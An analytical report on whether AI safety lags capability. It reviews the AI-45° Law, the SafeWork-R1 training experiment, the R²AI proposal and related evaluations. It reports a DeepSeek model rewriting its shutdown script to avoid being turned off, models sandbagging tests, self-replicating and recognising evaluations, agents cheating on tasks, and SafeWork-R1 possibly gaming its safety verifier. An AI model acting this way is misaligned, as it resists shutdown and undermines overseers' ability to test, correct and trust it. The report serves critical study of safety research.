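It is fairly easy to see whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but much harder to tell whether it would accept correction or shutdown when it has reasons not to. Progress on this second kind of safety looks weaker. Concordia AI found that loss-of-control safety stagnated in early 2026, after the highest risk index for that area had risen 50%. It treats honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities and intentions. Honesty scores in 2025 were poor.

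Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that models have become more able to escape control. Success rates in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute also found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to. It had no evidence that models attempted either spontaneously, so its results don't show that models have become more likely to try to escape control.

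DeepSeek's model did show some of that tendency. Without guardrails, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off, and with guardrails it did so in 12%. Concordia AI judged that the model had limited ability to replicate, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. A model with those limits is fairly easy to stop even if it resists shutdown, but the same resistance would be a bigger problem in a more capable successor.

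Safety tests are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. Concordia AI often saw signs that the DeepSeek model knew it was in an evaluation, including on the shutdown test, and therefore warns readers to treat those results with care. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or it might resist a shutdown it thinks is fictional. As models get better at spotting tests, a good score becomes weaker evidence of safety. Capability can then pull ahead of safety, or at least of anyone's knowledge of it, without any change in the scores.

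Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary work. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. Cheating matters more as people give agents longer jobs and check less of what they do.

### What companies do

Test scores leave out much of what Yang and colleagues complained about, such as whether developers plan for safety before they build. The record on such planning is mixed. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12. It also describes better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs.

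The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause development. Those pledges matter for the AI-45° Law because a red line protects people only if developers stop when they reach it. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which includes keeping control of very capable systems, and none earned more than a C− in that category. The reviewers credited the companies' research into how models work internally, monitoring of models' written reasoning and plans against loss of control, but considered these measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

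The grades are reviewers' judgements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and reporting. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so a low grade for one of them may partly reflect the missing response. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. These caveats cast little doubt on the weakened pledges, which are documented.

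Chinese developers often publish no safety results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. Most of the published results therefore came after the model's release, as Yang and colleagues described. The companies may have run tests privately, so this is evidence of a lag in disclosure and not necessarily in safety.

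Oversight during development may also be falling behind. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that capabilities had advanced faster than several practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems. The institute is particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Tests run just before release would come too late to address those risks.

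### Which kinds of safety lag

The laboratory's premise that safety lags behind capability is too broad. Safeguards against misuse have not clearly lagged in the best-defended closed models, and for some kinds of request they have probably improved faster than capability. They do lag in many other models, especially open-weight models under deliberate attack. This can be true even when the developer has made each version safer than the last, as DeepSeek has.

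The case for a lag is strongest for loss of control. Dangerous abilities in this area have grown, but the most recent quarterly results show no improvement in safety, and those results are less reliable because some models recognise when they are being tested. Companies' oversight of models during development also seems to lag. Both problems are harder to fix from outside than misuse, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers can't make a model honest.

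## What methods were proposed to close the gap, and what came of them?

Shanghai AI Laboratory wants developers to make safety part of how a model thinks, so that less depends on filters around it. The theory behind this approach dates from the December 2024 position paper, and the lab's main test of it was a model named SafeWork-R1, in July 2025.

### The Causal Ladder

The practical half of that paper is the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Yang and colleagues modelled it on the Ladder of Causation, in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions by how much it takes to answer them. A headache drug illustrates his three rungs:

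- **Association:** Do people who take the drug recover more often? Past records can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Would more people recover if doctors gave them the drug? Records can mislead here, because healthier people may be the ones who take it.
- **Counterfactuals:** Would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it? Even a good experiment may not settle that, since nobody sees the same patient both ways.

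Pearl's central point is that data from one rung generally can't answer questions on the rung above. Yang and colleagues match each rung with a layer of safety methods:

| Pearl's rung | Safety layer | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Approximate alignment | Supervised fine-tuning: developers train the model on answers that reflect human values |
| Intervention | Intervention | Mechanistic interpretability: researchers alter a model's internal features and watch its behaviour change |
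| Counterfactuals | Reflection | Value reflection: the model deliberates about its own actions and choices |

They also define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The higher levels depend more on the reflection layer.

The layers match Pearl's rungs well for interpretability, where researchers change a cause to see its effect. Elsewhere the match is loose, because Pearl's rungs rank what a reasoner can work out, while the layers mostly rank what people do to a model. The intervention layer includes learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. That changes the model, but so does supervised fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues put in the alignment layer. The intervention layer also includes prompting a model to write like Shakespeare, which has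 little to do with causal reasoning.

The laboratory's researchers haven't kept to these placements either. When Sun and colleagues extended the ladder in 2025, they listed learning from human feedback, a well-known method, under alignment instead of intervention, without arguing for the change. This suggests that Pearl's theory doesn't determine where a method belongs.

A more ambitious version of the ladder would include a testable prediction. If Pearl's rule applies to safety, no amount of training on good examples could produce safety that depends on counterfactual reasoning, and researchers could look for tasks where such training fails. Yang and colleagues make no such prediction and call the ladder a taxonomy. It is a reasonable way to sort methods, but it doesn't explain why a method works or show how much safety each layer adds, which a developer would have to know to find its place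 on the 45° chart.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

For its experiment, the laboratory took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images, and applied a training recipe named SafeLadder. The recipe consists of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data. *SafeWork-R1* describes four stages:

1. The model learns to reason at length from worked examples, many of them produced by stronger models.
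2. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, improves general abilities first and then safety, values and general abilities together.
3. More reinforcement learning favours shorter reasoning, because reasoning models often write out harmful material on the way to a safe answer.
4. The model learns to search the web and to state how confident it is.

In the second stage, the researchers raised capability before safety because they had noticed that models tend to forget safety when they later train on complex tasks, and that more capable models handle safety tasks better. On Zhou's chart, this stage moves right (more capability) and then up (more safety), so the two improve together over the whole run but not at every step.

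Three models, called verifiers, help score the answers. The safety verifier sorts answers into six categories, including unnecessary refusal. The value verifier assesses whether an answer fits human values. The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses by treating a correct answer given with low confidence as a bad example.

The search stage contains the nearest thing to an automatic version of the 45° rule. Training for accuracy alone can make a model overconfident, so the researchers also reward reliability, meaning that the model's confidence matches whether it is right. The weight on reliability, λ, changes as training goes on:

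new λ = λ × exp(β(0.9 − U))

U is the model's current reliability and β sets the size of the adjustment. If β is 1, the weight rises by 22% when reliability is 0.7 and falls by about 5% when it is 0.95. Training thus emphasizes reliability more whenever it is too low. But the rule is set to a fixed level of reliability, not to equal progress in safety and capability, so it is closer to a safety threshold than to a 45° line.

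The method seems to have worked fairly well. Across four search tests, accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, while the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43% to 8%. Confident errors don't automatically fall as models improve. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the same tests (49% against 36%) but was also confidently wrong more often (46% against 28%).

### What the gains amount to

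The laboratory reports average improvements of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. These must be relative gains, because the gains in percentage points are much smaller:

| Tests | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | 25.8 |
| Two value tests | 49.9 | 64.9 | 15.0 |
| Five general tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 7.7 |

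The relative gains on the six safety and value tests average about 48%, close to the reported figure. Without one test, SIUO, the average would be about 30%. SIUO pairs text and pictures that are harmless separately but call for a careful answer in combination, and the model's score on it rose from 38.2 to 90.5.

The five general tests also exclude IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The score on that test fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory describes this as no significant drop, but 11 points is more than the average gain on the five general tests.

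Plotted as coordinates, the two headline percentages give an angle of about 74°, and the point gains on the safety and general tests give 73°. An angle that steep would suit a model that started below the 45° line, but the base model's raw averages, 63 for safety and 61 for capability, already put it on the line, and SafeWork-R1 finished 20 points above it. Under a literal reading of the two-sided law, that is too much safety. The laboratory instead presents the result as achieving the law, which makes sense only if the chart is an illustration and not a measurement.

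The experiment shows that safety and capability scores can both rise in one post-training run on a fixed base model. The safety training may still have limited the gain in capability. To find out, the laboratory would have to compare SafeWork-R1 with a version that received only the general training.

The law is also about what happens as models become more capable, and a single base model can't test that. The laboratory applied SafeLadder to three other models, one of which was the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After training, the small version averaged 84.1 on the four safety tests and 52.2 on the five general ones. Going from the small version to the large one therefore adds about 17 points of capability but only 5 of safety, an angle of about 17°. The untrained base models differ by about 17 and 6 points, so the slope was much the same before SafeLadder as after it. (One of the small model's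 reported gains doesn't match the scores beside it, but no correction brings either slope near 45°.)

SafeLadder thus made both sizes much safer but did not make safety rise faster with size. The comparison is a little unfair to SafeLadder, because the safety scores are close to their maximum and the larger version fails about a third less often than the smaller one. Still, the result is not encouraging, and it is the closest the experiment comes to testing the law.

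### The judge that trained the model also tested it

The researchers organised the safety verifier's training data into 10 major risk categories and 400 subcategories, chosen to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks. The verifier used to train SafeWork-R1 was therefore trained on the kinds of risk in the tests. This isn't the same as training on the test questions, but SafeWork-R1's gains may be smaller on unfamiliar risks.

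The red-teaming results have a more serious problem. Testers used about 30 known jailbreak methods as well as automated attacks, and measured how often each model's response was harmless:

| Model | Single-message attacks | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.4% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| SafeWork-R1 | 95.4% | 90.2% |

The judge was the same safety verifier that had scored SafeWork-R1's answers during training. It was right 86% of the time on the laboratory's own test set. Researchers who read some of the conversations noticed that SafeWork-R1 added more warnings than other models, and that its answers sometimes contained harmful content without getting a high harm score from the verifier. The laboratory concludes that the verifier may miss subtler kinds of harm. Alternatively, the model may have learned to get good scores from the verifier,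 perhaps by attaching warnings to answers it should not have given. The improvement over the base model is probably real, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the test with a different judge.

Some results don't depend on the verifier. For example, GPT-4o graded the test for excessive refusals, and 237 people compared SafeWork-R1 with four other models in conversation. They rated it about as highly as the leading models, though the conversation topics came from SIUO and one of the value tests.

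The laboratory also believes SafeWork-R1 has an "intrinsic safety mindset". The laboratory measured how much information the model's internal states carried about a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks at words such as "remember" and "avoid". This is weak evidence of a mindset, because a model that had only learned to write warnings might produce the same peaks.

In a separate experiment, the system generated four possible continuations at each step of an answer, and other models scored them for safety, values and knowledge. Choosing the best one each time raised the safety score on 1,000 internal prompts from 77.1 to 93.8. The size of the gain suggests that training had not fully built safety into the model and that outside help still matters.

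### R²AI and the argument by induction

In September 2025, Sun and colleagues proposed a longer-term plan, R²AI, short for "resistant and resilient AI". They contrast two approaches. "Make AI Safe" means adding safety to a finished model through fine-tuning, red-teaming and guardrails. "Make Safe AI" means designing a system to be safe from the start, for instance with mathematical guarantees. They prefer the second approach, but think existing versions of it fail in a changing world where nobody can foresee every risk. By their definition, SafeWork-R1 mostly belongs to "Make AI Safe", since the laboratory changed a finished model.

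The proposed alternative, coevolution, is modelled on the immune system. A fast safety model filters routine threats and passes difficult cases to a slower one that reasons about them. Both train against an artificial attacker in a "safety wind tunnel", where a verifier decides whether each response was safe. Attacks from real use go back into the wind tunnel, so the defences keep adapting.

Sun and colleagues support the plan with a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds at every step by showing that it holds at the first step and that, whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Let Aₜ be the system at step t and M the safety margin, the set of conditions under which the system counts as safe.

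1. Some early system is safe: Aₜ ∈ M at t = t₀.
2. If a system is safe, its upgrade is safe too: Aₜ ∈ M implies Aₜ₊₁ ∈ M.
3. Therefore every later system is safe.

The logic is valid, but the second step assumes almost everything that safety researchers are trying to achieve. The first step is doubtful too, because the UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Small uncertainties also compound. If each upgrade has a 95% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 20 in a row do so is about 36%. Keeping that chance above 90% would require about 99.5% confidence in each upgrade. Developers would need a very accurate verifier to reach that level, and SafeWork-R1's verifier was wrong about one time in seven on the laboratory's own test set. A more capable system may also be better at recognising tests, so verification could become harder with each upgrade.

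Sun and colleagues expect failures. If a system crosses a red line, their reset-and-recover procedure halts it, redefines the safety margin and uses trusted earlier versions to rebuild a system that people can verify as safe. The induction then restarts from the rebuilt system. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the proof. If the margin M can change after a failure, "safe" no longer means the same thing throughout, and a system could have stayed inside the old margin and still been dangerous. The procedure also works only if people notice the failure and can still stop the system. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, for example, once people have downloaded it.

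Sun and colleagues' plan carries a further risk because they want systems to form their own goals. They cite a hypothesis that AI becomes most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the ability to act and self-generated goals. Some researchers respond by trying to build AI that works as a tool and has no such goals. Sun and colleagues would instead let goals develop under continual supervision, because they think safety-aligned goals would keep a system's behaviour consistent in new situations. They may be right, but this approach makes the plan depend even more on a verifier that can detect when the goals drift. The paper reports no experiments, so R²AI remains a proposal.

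### Uptake by late 2026

The clearest applications of the AI-45° Law come from the laboratory itself. SafeWork-R1, R²AI and the laboratory's risk reports all mention it by name. Zhou's Tsinghua web page, dated August 2026, still lists the paper by Yang and colleagues among his selected publications.

Zhou has also kept making essentially the same argument he made in 2024, now to wider audiences. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he wrote in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of China's internet regulator, that the country needs to stop treating AI safety as an afterthought. The article shows that the regulator's magazine was willing to publish his views, but not that the regulator has adopted his law.

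The July 2026 interview in which he compared AI development to mountain climbing doesn't mention the law either. Fan and Jiang report that he also compared AI to a tiger cub, which looks adorable when small but may turn on people once grown. This comparison is awkward for anyone who hopes to prove safety by induction, because a cub's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave as an adult.

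China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, shares the AI-45° Law's theme of balance. This is weak evidence of influence, because coordinating development with safety is already national policy. Zhou praised that policy's long consistency in the same interview.

Research from American universities offers more direct support for the idea of training safety and capability together. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a way to reduce the trade-off between safety and usefulness, not as an application of the AI-45° Law. The method adds safety training between a model's initial training and its post-training, earlier than SafeLadder does. For both harmful and ordinary requests, the model writes out the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, and then trains on the best of what it has written.

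They tested three sizes of Qwen3, and left benchmarks that shared sources with their training data out of the main averages:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | General score | Angle on a 45° chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 | 37° |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 | 47° |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 | 72° |

Both scores rose in every case, but the same method produced very different angles. The largest model started with a high general score, so it had less room to improve and its path looks steeper. The angle from a single training run, including SafeWork-R1's 74°, therefore depends on the model's starting point as well as the method.

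Zhao and colleagues also addressed the forgetting that led the laboratory to train capability first. Their models kept most of their safety after further fine-tuning on general data alone. This matters because companies often adapt a model to their own tasks without adding safety data. It is a milder test than deliberately trying to train the safety out, though, and the largest of these models has only 8 billion parameters.
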